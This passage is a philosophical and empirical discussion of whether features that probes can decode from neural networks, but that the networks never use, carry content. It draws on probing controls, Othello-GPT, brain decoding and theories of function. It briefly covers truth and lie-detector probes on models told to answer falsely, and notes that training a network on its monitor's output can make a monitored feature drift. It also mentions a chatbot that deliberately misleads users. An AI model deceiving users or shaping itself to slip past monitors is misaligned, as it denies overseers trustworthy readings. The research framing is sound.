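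A property can also be decodable because it correlates with something else. For example, the network described earlier counts proper names to find the subject of a sentence. If 80 percent of news passages and 20 percent of fictional ones contain many names, a genre probe that reads the count will be right 80 percent of the time. The network does read the direction the probe finds, but it uses it as a count of names, so the label "genre" is wrong.

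Layers with random weights often preserve information as well. For example, a layer might happen to rotate the state (p, t) into

h′ = (0.8p + 0.6t, 0.8t − 0.6p)

Neither number now equals the genre value t, but 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second does, and a linear probe will find those weights. Real layers do more than rotate, but Nikolaou and colleagues proved that even with random weights, a language model almost always gives different prompts different states.

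Finally, information can be left over from an earlier step. In the earlier example, the product of the numbers a and b shows whether they are equal. One layer computes ab and adds it to the stream, which becomes (a, b, ab). Later layers read only ab, but a and b remain in the stream. A theory that considers the whole network can still assign them content, because the layer that multiplies them uses them on every input. In the no-longer-read case, by contrast, the part of the network that read the feature is gone, for example after fine-tuning.

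### Properties that the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a chosen property was useless for the task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From about 393,000 sentence pairs, they selected the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense doesn't vary in these pairs, so a network trained on them can't use it to choose its answers. The researchers made a similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and compared the results with those from equally large samples of the full collection.

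They then probed the networks for the property using other sentences, in which the property varied. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one network design, which reads each sentence in both directions and averages the resulting internal states. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Word vectors at the start | Training pairs | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
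| Pretrained | Property varies | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Pretrained | Property constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Random | Property varies | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Random | Property constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

The property was almost equally decodable whether or not it varied in training. The choice of word vectors made a large difference, which suggests that the networks had copied much of the information forward from vectors produced by an earlier training task. Some of the information was still decodable when the vectors started out random.

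This is good evidence that a probe can succeed on a property the task doesn't need, but weaker evidence that nothing reads the property. Suppose t is +1 in every training passage for the two-number network. Then w·t is constant, and training may give w any value that makes this constant useful. If the finished network receives a passage with t = −1, its score changes by 2w. A network can therefore read a property that never varied in training, even though nobody intended it to. The selection was also imperfect, since the automatic tense labels agreed with the standard ones only about 89 percent of the time.

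A second experiment avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues gave networks pairs of strings made of the letters "a" and "b" and trained them to say whether both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in a random half of the strings. The presence of a "c" varied, and letting it change the answer would have increased the loss. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Probably nothing in the network ever read this feature, although the probe's success alone can't prove that. As they reduced the hidden state from 600 units to 10, the probe did worse, while the network's accuracy on its own task stayed about the same. Lack of space is apparently one reason networks discard information, and large networks have plenty of space.

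### Probes on untrained networks

An untrained network has learned nothing, so whatever a probe finds there must come from the input, the architecture or the probe's own training. Researchers have known for years that probes on untrained networks do surprisingly well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this as the basis for a statistical test, which compares a probe on the trained network with probes on 100 copies that have random weights. (The title refers to an experiment in which standard brain-imaging methods found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people.) If the trained network beats all 100 copies, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

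On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, linear probes for positive or negative sentiment did better than chance at every layer of BERT. They did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer, though their advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Probes can detect sentiment in the random copies because random word vectors still differ from one another, so a probe can learn which of them tend to occur in favourable reviews.

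The same paper used a milder control when probing for the locations of places. It kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomised all the layers above them. A linear probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in latitude and longitude, and a probe on the output of the random layers still explained about 38 percent. The trained layers did better, so they added something, but most of the location information the probe found was already in the word vectors.

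*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) probed the activations of a network that designs molecules for eleven chemical properties of 32,054 molecules, then repeated the probes on an untrained network with the same architecture. The untrained network's scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property. For drug-likeness, the probes explained 58.6 percent of the variance in the trained network and 58.1 percent in the untrained one. Training had rewarded drug-likeness, and only the trained network could design molecules that scored well on it. So the probes gave nearly the same results whether or not the network had learned to use drug-likeness. The comparison used only one set of random weights, but other sets are unlikely to produce an important gap.

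*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) comes closer to testing for features that training never used. It trained transformers to compute between 1 and 16 properties of permutations (rearrangements of a list) and probed them for properties they had not learned to compute. On average, the probes explained 21 percent of the variance after training on one property, 31 percent after eight and 30 percent after sixteen. They explained 21.5 percent in untrained transformers, so most of what the probes found was available without any training. The rest may be a by-product of training, or it may reflect steps used to compute several properties, in which case something in the network reads it.

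Some studies find a larger advantage for trained networks. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that, averaged over 247 grammatical tasks, probes on a randomly initialised model did significantly worse than probes on the trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measured how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and found a large difference where accuracy differed little. One of its comparisons replaced all of ELMo's layers above the word vectors with random rotations and reflections, which lose no information but may leave it in a less convenient form.

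The features in an untrained network are still read. The layers above them also have random weights, so changing almost any direction will change the output. But these layers do nothing useful with the features, like the component that computed s = 3t. Untrained networks provide evidence about where a feature came from, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether a trained network reads it.

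### What moves the probe and what moves the output

Tiwari and colleagues intervened on a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was following instructions to answer factual questions incorrectly. They divided the probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 16,384. Removing features that had large weights only in the probe changed far fewer answers than removing features that also mattered to the model.

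The model does read something along the probe's direction, though that direction only partly matches what the model reads. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole direction, 18.1 percent of the answers changed between "true" and "false". Removing just sixteen features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 12.1 percent. Removing the sixteen that aligned best with the probe changed 6.8 percent, although this moved the probe's output more than three times as far.

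The ranking method is also partly responsible. A feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose sixteen features by how much they contributed to the probe's output, removing them changed 17.6 percent of the answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, present a stronger candidate for an unread feature. They traced which internal features raised a probe's score on a prompt and which raised the score of the model's next token, then removed the features found in only one trace. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that only the toxicity probe depended on lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the most likely next token on any prompt. Removing the features that only the next token depended on changed that token on every prompt but barely changed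 the probe's score.

Part of this contrast follows from how the features were chosen, since removing a feature that doesn't appear in the trace for the next token is unlikely to change that token. But the result shows that such features can account for about 60 percent of a probe's score. Removing the features that appeared in both traces lowered the score just as much, by 66 points, and changed the next token on 38 percent of prompts. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the features that only the probe depended on lowered its score by 29 percent and changed a quarter of the next tokens. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing them didn't change the truthfulness probe's score.

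The toxicity result still doesn't show that nothing reads the feature. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes an insult and continues "The platform", after which the model predicts "removed". The quotation's toxicity may not matter for that prediction, but it could matter a great deal if the next sentence is about whether the platform was right. The model may therefore read the feature only on some inputs, or only at later positions.

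Counting changed answers also misses small effects. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names, using a task in which the model must supply the name that a sentence hasn't repeated. Removing one such feature lowered the right name's logit lead over the wrong one by 0.67 on average, which roughly halves its odds. Yet the model still answered 98 percent of prompts correctly with fifteen of these features removed at once, so an experimenter who recorded only the answers would have concluded that nothing reads them.

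These percentages measure how often an answer changes, and they depend on the features, prompts and outputs the researchers chose, so they can't be used to estimate how common unread features are. The "c" in the random strings is a more convincing example than any of the safety-related features, because the designers of the task made sure the network had no use for it.

### How much of the activations a property explains

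A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how prominent a property is. Suppose that h = (10s, 0.1f), where s and f are independent and each is +1 or −1. A linear probe can read f perfectly, but f accounts for only 0.01 percent of the variance in h. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure a property's share of the variance by reversing the usual direction of probing. Their "encoding probe" predicts the activations from a list of properties. They then refit the probe without one property and see how much more of the variance it fails to explain.

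They applied this to wav2vec2, a speech model, after fine-tuning it to recognise who is speaking. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds better than a baseline that always guesses the most common one. But leaving speech sounds out of the encoding probe barely changed the unexplained variance, while leaving out the speaker's identity raised it to nearly 100 percent. The information about speech sounds may be left over from the original training, in which case it is a feature that something used to read.

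That is only a guess, because a small feature can have a large effect. A later layer could multiply 0.1f by 100 and depend on it as much as on anything else. Shen and colleagues say that their method is observational and can't establish what the model does with a property.

Their method is more informative about wrong labels. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe for grammar might succeed just by recognising words. If so, adding grammar to an encoding probe that already has the words shouldn't help. In BERT and the speech models, it did help. So the words alone don't explain why grammar is decodable, unless the word vectors Shen and colleagues used lacked information about the words that the grammatical labels supplied.

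### A board that the network does read

Othello-GPT has features that track the board, and there is evidence that the network reads them. The network described in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) has eight layers and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It receives only the list of moves so far, not the board itself. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes can identify the contents of the squares with more than 99 percent accuracy from the fourth layer onwards.

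That accuracy alone would leave open all the possibilities above. The evidence that the network uses its representation of the board comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which changed the board in the network's activations in 1,000 test cases and found that the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. In one case the next layer restored a disc that the researchers had flipped, presumably because the list of moves still implied its old colour. The change lasted only when they repeated it in later layers. One would expect the network to use this feature because the task needs it, since whether a move is legal depends on the discs around it.

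The label mattered here too. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes linear directions for "mine" and "yours", not for black and white. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let c be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when mc = 1, and a linear probe can't compute this product, just as it couldn't compute ab. An experimenter who tried only linear probes for black and white would probably have missed a feature that the network reads on every move.

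Even these features may go unread at the end of the network. The last step turns 512 numbers into scores for about 60 possible moves, so roughly 450 dimensions of the final state can't affect the scores, except perhaps by changing its overall scale. If part of the board's description lies in those dimensions, it is left over from the layers that computed the legal moves.

### What the brain can decode and what predicts behaviour

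Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with decoders of brain activity. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, reanalysed two brain-imaging experiments with 15 participants each. Participants had looked at 92 pictures of objects in one experiment and 118 in the other. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell animate objects from inanimate ones from activity in small clusters of voxels, which are cubes of brain tissue two or three millimetres wide. Other people, recruited online, sorted the same pictures into the two categories as fast as they could.

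If the brain draws roughly the same boundary as the classifier, people should sort pictures far from the boundary faster than pictures near it. Grootswagers and colleagues therefore looked for voxels where greater distance went with faster reactions. In the first experiment, the classifiers succeeded at 11,745 voxels, and distance predicted reaction times for animate things at 6,410 of these (55 percent). In the second, they succeeded at 8,824 voxels, and distance predicted reaction times for animate things at 2,015 (23 percent). For inanimate things, no voxel in either experiment showed the relation. Classifiers could tell faces from bodies at 10,661 voxels, but distance predicted reaction times for faces at only 226.

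This is weaker evidence of use than the Othello-GPT experiments. Grootswagers and colleagues didn't change anyone's brain activity, and they say the correlation doesn't imply a causal link. The people in the scanner weren't sorting the pictures either. *Decoding the Brain*, a philosophical discussion of these methods, says that when decoded information predicts behaviour, this supports the claim that the brain uses the information, or at least could use it.

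The voxels that failed to predict behaviour aren't necessarily unread either. Some may have failed because the data were noisy. The second experiment, for example, used only 27 pictures of animate things. The share of voxels that predicted reaction times was lower in the early visual areas than in later areas along the pathway for recognising objects. But the later areas depend on the early ones for nearly all their input, so activity in the early areas is certainly read. The later areas probably use it as information about edges and textures, from which the brain then works out whether the thing is alive.

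## Whether someone or something outside the network can supply the content

An engineer who attaches a probe to the genre direction t can use the probe's output to sort passages, set off a warning or fill in a table in a research paper. Each of these uses gives t an effect it lacks inside the network. The engineer also supplies a standard of correctness, by which putting a short story in the news folder is a mistake. But it is unclear whether the resulting content belongs to the network, to the engineer or to a larger system that includes the probe.

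### The experimenter as receiver

In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) distinguish between two possible receivers of a brain signal, the experimenter who records it and the rest of the cortex. They argue that many imaging researchers show only that the experimenter can interpret a signal, but describe the result as if the brain could too. Unlike Dretske, they think information requires a receiver.

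They give the example of a thermostat whose gauge sends a current along a wire to a heater. One heater might run for as long as the current flows, while another might switch on or off each time a current arrives. The same current has different meanings in the two thermostats, and nobody could discover the difference by measuring the wire. Similarly, the primary visual cortex preserves the layout of the retina, so an experimenter can work out where an object is from where the activity occurs. But it isn't obvious how the rest of the brain could detect that two active neurons are close together. One patient has roughly normal maps of this kind despite a severe loss of vision across much of the visual field.

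By this standard, t carries no information for the network. However, de-Wit and colleagues accept the experimenter as a proper receiver when the purpose is to inform the experimenter, as in lie detection or checking whether a coma patient is conscious. An engineer with a genre probe is a receiver of this sort. That makes t informative, but only in the way that a measles rash is informative to a doctor without being a belief of the patient's.

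### Probes, monitors and new layers

Suppose a researcher fits the genre probe once, records its accuracy and deletes it. Nothing the network does afterwards depends on the probe, so there is little reason to count it as part of the system. Baker and colleagues allow that a scientist can be the user of a system's representations, but they point out that such use usually depends on the system's own use of them. In one of their examples, a bird pretends to be injured to lead a predator away from its young. The bird can exploit the predator's representation of it as easy prey only because the predator uses that representation to hunt. A probe for grammatical number similarly depends on the network's use of p to choose verbs, whereas the network makes no use of t for a probe to depend on.

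Baker and colleagues also describe outside uses that change the content. For example, a security system could identify people by their brain waves, treating each pattern as a signature and ignoring whatever it represents in the brain.

A permanent monitor is more plausibly part of the system. Suppose an engineer connects the genre probe to a switch. Whenever the probe gives "news" a probability above 50 percent, the switch sends the passage to a second program instead of printing the network's verb. Setting t to 0 makes this probability 50 percent for every passage, so news no longer reaches the second program. If the upstream part wrongly sets t to −1 for a news article, changing it to +1 correctly sends the article to the second program.

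So t meets all of Harding's criteria in the combined system when the task is directing passages, but it still fails two of them in the network alone when the task is choosing verbs. The engineer hasn't changed the network, so the new verdict depends on including the switch in the system and choosing a task that involves it. Something can read a system without becoming part of it, as a thermometer does with a patient. The switch has a stronger claim to being part of the system because it determines what the combined system does next. A monitor that writes to a log nobody opens is more like the idle component that computed s = 3t.

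The engineer could also train a new output layer on t while the rest of the network stays frozen, as in transfer learning. A linear probe is also a layer of weights trained on frozen features, so the formula d = b·t from the earlier example, which predicts whether the next sentence contains a date, could describe either. In either case, the layer is a new internal reader if d influences the next sentence the network writes, and a monitor if d appears only on an engineer's screen.

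Fitting a probe is also a kind of selection. It favours the probe's weights because they produce the right labels, but it doesn't favour the weights that write t, so t still has no function on Neander's or Millikan's theory. One could instead apply Papineau's scheme to the probe alone and ask when its response succeeded. Answering "news" succeeded when the researcher had labelled the passage "news", so t = +1 would mean that the passage has, or would get, that label. On this reading the probe gives t a content, but the content comes from the researcher's labels.

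### Brains that adapt to a decoder

A brain–computer interface gives an outside reader a much larger role. Electrodes record activity from a person's or animal's brain, and a decoder turns it into commands for a cursor or a robotic arm. Baker and colleagues suggest that activity that correlates with an intended movement but doesn't drive any muscles could be ideal for such an interface. This activity would resemble an unread feature, at least with respect to the muscles.

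Researchers often choose a decoder by how well it predicts movements from earlier recordings, just as they would judge a probe. But Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023), in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, report that better predictions don't necessarily give the user better control. The user sees the cursor move, notices errors and adapts. *Decoding arm speed during reaching* describes how this adaptation can change the neural activity. When monkeys switch from moving an arm to moving a cursor through the interface, most of the recorded neurons change their preferred direction, the direction of movement for which they fire most.

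Some adaptation takes only tens to hundreds of trials and seems to work by changing the user's aim. Suppose an experimenter alters the decoder so that every command turns 45 degrees anticlockwise. A monkey can then move the cursor straight up by aiming up and to the right, which produces the pattern of activity for "up and to the right". That pattern may still mean "up and to the right" if we judge by its role in the brain, but it means "up" if we judge by what the decoder does with it.

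The decoder plays a larger part in slower learning. Dadarlat and colleagues describe experiments in which neurons that the decoder reads come to behave differently from neighboring neurons that it doesn't read. Experimenters have also altered the decoder for only some of the neurons and found changes specific to those neurons, which emerged over several days. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* also describes this method of altering the decoder.

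This is a good reason to count the decoder as part of the system. The activity is as it is partly because of what the decoder does with it, and learning from feedback is one of the processes that Millikan and Shea accept as a source of functions. A frozen network doesn't adapt to a probe in this way, since the weights that write t would be the same if nobody had installed one. (If engineers train a network on its own monitor's output, the network can adapt to the monitor, and the monitored feature may come to track something else.)

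But an outside reader's success doesn't show that a feature already had the relevant content. Rodents have learned to control the pitch of a sound with activity in their visual cortex, as quickly and accurately as with their motor cortex. It would be strange to conclude that their visual cortex had represented pitch all along. Its ordinary role still mattered, because animals that learned the task with the lights on couldn't do it with the lights off, and vice versa.

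### Original and derived content

Philosophers call content derived if it depends on someone else's conventions or purposes, and original or intrinsic if it doesn't. As Egan explains in *How to Think about Mental Content*, marks on a page get their meaning from conventions, while mental states supposedly don't. The word "news" on the engineer's folder clearly has derived content, and the monitored direction t seems to have it too.

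Not all content can be derived. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) cites Millikan's suggestion that the meaning of symbols depends on mental representations, so appealing to persons can't explain mental representations. This is an objection to explaining human thought by outside interpreters, but not to explaining t by them, because the engineer can already think about news.

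Derived content can also be false. A petrol gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is wrong, even though it shows the amount of petrol only because people built it to. But nobody thinks the car holds a false belief. Similarly, if t has its content because an engineer uses it to sort passages, a wrong value is an error in the engineer's sorting system, not a false belief held by the network. So if the truth direction means "true" only because researchers labelled the probe's examples as true or false, a lie detector based on its value can't by itself show that the model disbelieves what it writes.

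### Deployment functions

The philosopher Iwan Williams has developed a theory on which people's purposes fix the content of a network's states, even if those people know nothing about the states. Williams's talk, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, was on the programme of the ESPP (2026) conference on philosophy and psychology in July. It defines what Williams calls deployment functions at two levels:

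- A system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design it, deploy it or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next token. Its components get their functions from how they help it answer.

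The philosopher Clint Hurshman argued that the components of opaque networks can't get functions from anyone's intentions, since engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about them. Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this. Williams argues that the minerals still had the function of forming those structures, because that was how the minerals helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

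The account allows for error because a system with a deployment function is supposed to do something. For Williams, a component that stops contributing malfunctions, whereas on Cummins's definition of functions it just has a different role. A state misrepresents if it has the function of carrying information about something and fails to do so. If people deploy the two-number network to choose verbs, the number direction p contributes by carrying information about the subject's number, so a wrong value of p misrepresents the subject.

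This also suggests an answer to the problem of raters who all believe the myth about old windows. If people deploy the chatbot to give true answers, its states can have the function of tracking the truth about glass, regardless of what training rewarded.

Williams doesn't discuss probes or monitors, but the two definitions seem to imply that a monitored feature can have content. When people deploy the network with the genre probe to sort passages, t contributes by carrying information about genre, so it has that function. It therefore represents genre, and it misrepresents a short story when t = +1. Without the probe, t contributes to nothing that anyone uses the system for, so it doesn't have that function. Training history makes no difference, so this applies both to the version of t that was never read and to the version that is no longer read. If two companies run identical copies of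 the network and only one has installed the probe, t represents genre only in that company's copy.

However, intending a direction to represent something isn't enough to make it do so. Suppose a company installs a lie detector built on a direction that tracks whether a statement contains the word "not". The detector's deployment function is to identify lies, but if negation has nothing to do with lying in the text it receives, the direction doesn't contribute to that function and so doesn't represent lies. Intermediate cases are harder. If lies and honest statements are equally common and the detector correctly classifies about 60 percent of each, the direction carries only about 0.03 bits of information about lying. That is a tiny contribution, and the definitions don't set a minimum.

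Even an outside reader with a definite purpose can leave it unclear what t represents. Suppose t follows sentence length, and the monitor works because news sentences are usually long. One could say that t contributes by carrying information about genre, in which case a high t for a long sentence from a story is an error. But the minerals' function was to form plates, which is how they made the concrete durable. By analogy, t's function would be to carry information about length, which is how it helps to sort passages by genre. Then t is correct about the long sentence, and the mistake is in using length as a guide to genre.

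Williams argues that deployment functions suit interpretability research better than functions based on training, because researchers usually want to explain how a model performs the tasks people now use it for. That seems right for much of this research, but it is less convincing for safety research, which is often about models that do something nobody deployed them to do. If a chatbot deliberately misleads its users, the state that leads it to do so doesn't contribute to answering their questions. On Williams's theory, this can count as a malfunction, but it is hard to see how the state could get the content that would explain the deception.

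### Content as a gloss

Egan goes further and makes content depend on what a theorist is trying to explain. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she denies that any special relation connects a mental state with what it is about. She treats the attribution of content to a state as a gloss, an informal description that serves some purpose.

Her main example is David Marr's theory of early vision. It describes a filter that takes the light intensity at each point of an image and computes how quickly the intensity changes across the image. Egan says that the filter's inputs and outputs have mathematical content, since they represent the arguments and values of the function it computes. The filter would compute the same function if it were part of an auditory system. Cognitive content, such as "there is an edge here", appears only in the gloss,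 which theorists add to connect the mathematics with the ability to see.

Egan imagines an identical mechanism on a planet where light behaves differently, so that its states vary with shadows instead of edges. Detecting shadows helps creatures there to see. Theorists on Earth would say that the mechanism represents edges, while theorists on the other planet would say that it represents shadows. A textbook for both planets could say that it represents "edgedows", which covers both. Egan doesn't think that any of these is the one true content. Likewise, a theorist might say that a frog's state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether the aim is to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how its visual system works.

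Egan insists that use is crucial, so this view doesn't let researchers attribute any content they like to t. A correlation or a match in structure justifies a cognitive content only if the device uses the state in a way that helps with the task the theorist wants to explain. In the two-number network, t presumably has mathematical content as the value of the weighted sum u·x. A theorist has a reason to add that t represents news when explaining how the network and its monitor sort passages, but not when explaining how the network chooses verbs. Error is also relative to the task, so a wrong value of t would be a mistake only when the task is sorting passages.

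Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that uncertainty about whether a toad's neurons represent food or a moving shape doesn't make their content depend on our interests. Many attributions would still be wrong because of how the mechanism works and the environment it is in. Orlandi compares the case to an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context. Realists can likewise say that t's content could depend on whether a monitor is attached without depending on what a theorist finds interesting.

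Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that deflationary views like Egan's either misdescribe scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism, the view that there are no representations. Either collapse might happen with t. If facts about the monitor justify the gloss, a realist can say that those facts give t its content. If nothing about the system justifies the gloss, we could drop it without losing any part of the explanation.

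Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that Egan treats vehicles as real but their contents as a gloss, although neuroscientists can't identify the vehicles without assigning contents. Neuroscientists look for a signal that varies with, say, the onset of a cue, assume provisionally that it represents the cue, and revise their ideas of the vehicle and its content together. The objection is especially strong for unread features. Researchers can find p without labels, by tracing which direction affects the choice of verb. In a large network with hundreds of unread dimensions, only the labels pick out one direction as the one for genre, and different examples might pick out another. Egan could reply that the direction is still there once someone has found it, but the network does nothing to distinguish it from the other unread directions.

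### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues describe three levels at which researchers use the word "representation", and they don't choose between theories of this kind. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for some goal or be in a usable format. At Level 3, the system must actually use it. They don't rank the levels, since each serves different research.

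On its own, the genre direction t is a representation at Level 1. It is also one at Level 2 if usability by a linear decoder is enough, but it isn't one at Level 3. Information can be usable without being useful, as when a rat's brain encodes the texture of a maze's walls but the rat only needs to find the exit. The monitor makes t a Level 3 representation for the combined system.

A drawback of Level 3 is that someone who studies only representations in use will miss how those not yet in use contribute to learning. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound, without knowing what it means. The memory doesn't yet help the person understand or answer anyone, but it will once they learn the language.

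At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster about the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. Some thought at a higher level than they published, but nobody did the reverse. Although the sample was small and self-selected, the result suggests that when some researchers report that a brain area "represents" something, they have in mind a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

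Baker and colleagues conclude that, in scientific explanation, the question of which notion is really representation loses much of its force when several notions are legitimate. This resolves some disputes about what a network represents. An engineer who says that the network represents genre, meaning that a linear probe can recover genre from it, doesn't disagree with a philosopher who says that the network doesn't represent genre, meaning that it never uses that information.

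But the framework mostly restates the harder question of whether t can be wrong. Level 1 doesn't allow for error. At Level 2, error is relative to a goal or decoder that a researcher has chosen, and at Level 3, t isn't a representation until something uses it. So none of the levels gives the unread t a standard of correctness that comes from the network. Baker and colleagues also accept that it sometimes matters whether something really has a property, such as when deciding whether a person is responsible for a crime or an animal is in pain. Deciding whether a model has lied seems to be another such case. It depends on what the model believes, and they allow that a system could have representations at all three levels without having beliefs.

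### When the loose use of "representation" is enough

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend machine learning's looser, technical use of "representation" within limits. They call it "well motivated and useful" because it lets engineers compare and manipulate a model's internal encodings without a theory of what fixes their content. Researchers need such a theory when they draw stronger conclusions about what a model represents.

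Landau and Keren use the example of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues reported that as models get larger and better, inputs that produce similar activations in one model increasingly do so in others, even when the models handle different kinds of data. They suggest that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that this similarity doesn't determine what the activations represent. They also cite a study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches, and that many of the reported similarities disappeared after they controlled for this.

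Unread features are another reason for caution. Suppose two networks have the same hidden state, h = (p, t), but one has the output y = 2p and the other has y = 2t. Each measures the similarity of two passages as

K = pp′ + tt′

where p′ and t′ belong to the second passage. The two networks agree perfectly about every pair of passages, although each ignores the number that the other uses. A measure of this kind can't show that two models have the same view of the world, because it counts features that they read and features that they don't read equally.

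The realist's best reply to pluralism is that explaining behaviour requires actual use. Baker and colleagues agree that states which are only potentially useful can't explain how a system performs its tasks. Orlandi adds that realists want to know why describing a system in terms of content predicts what it does. If we say p = +1 means "the subject is plural", we can predict a plural verb, and a realist can explain this success by the information p carries and the network's use of it. If we say t = +1 means "news", we can't predict anything about the verb, so there is no success to explain. With the monitor attached, we can use the same description to predict where the passage will go, but the explanation now has to include the probe and the engineer who labelled its examples.
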